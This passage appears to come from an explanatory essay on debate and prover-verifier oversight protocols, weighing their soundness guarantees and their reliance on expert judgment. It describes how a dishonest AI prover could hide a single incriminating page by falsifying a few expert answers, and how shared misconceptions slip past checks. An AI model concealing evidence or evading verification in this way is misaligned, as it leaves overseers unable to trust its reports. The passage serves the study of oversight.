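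This soundness result is weaker than the one for rewinding. Bob needs roughly as much computing power as Alice, so a developer who upgrades Alice has to upgrade Bob as well. Bob also wins only on average over questions from some source, so there may be rare questions that Alice always wins. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the developer still has to train a model to play it.

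### Claims that depend on human judgment

These protocols are attractive for questions of human judgment mainly because they don't need a theory of it. The verifier treats the expert as an oracle and asks a few questions. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is also a natural requirement here, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes when a handful of their answers change shouldn't be trusted much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority view of several people.

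That works for some tasks, such as deciding whether most readers would find a text misleading, but less well for the examples that motivate the research. In Guan and colleagues' example of the company records, a single page may contain the only evidence. Chen and colleagues start with a contract in which every passage has to be correct. For the maths grader, one bad step can invalidate a proof.

Redundancy helps little in such cases. Suppose five experts judge each of 500 pages and the majority decides. This protects against one expert's mistake. But to hide a single incriminating page that all five experts would flag, a prover has to falsify only three of the 2,500 answers. A verifier would have to check well over half of the answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the three.

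An honest opponent could point to the relevant page. For tasks like these, a developer may therefore have to choose between asking experts about most of the material and trusting at least one of two AI models to report what it finds. Chen and colleagues do not establish which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

The single-prover protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even if the verifier is too weak to run it. For the company's records, someone has to specify which questions to ask about each page and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where people don't know how to do the task, which may be when people most want help from a stronger AI.

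Even with a good description, the protocols for oracles define correctness by the expert's answers. If all the experts share a misconception, a protocol can work perfectly and still confirm a conclusion that contains it. Robustness protects against scattered errors in a small share of answers, but not against a mistake that affects most of them.

It's also unclear how well people can judge small pieces of an argument in isolation. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied widely, and combining them gave an unreliable result. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their theorem because a bound on how often a false claim passes is meaningless if people can't agree on which claims are false.
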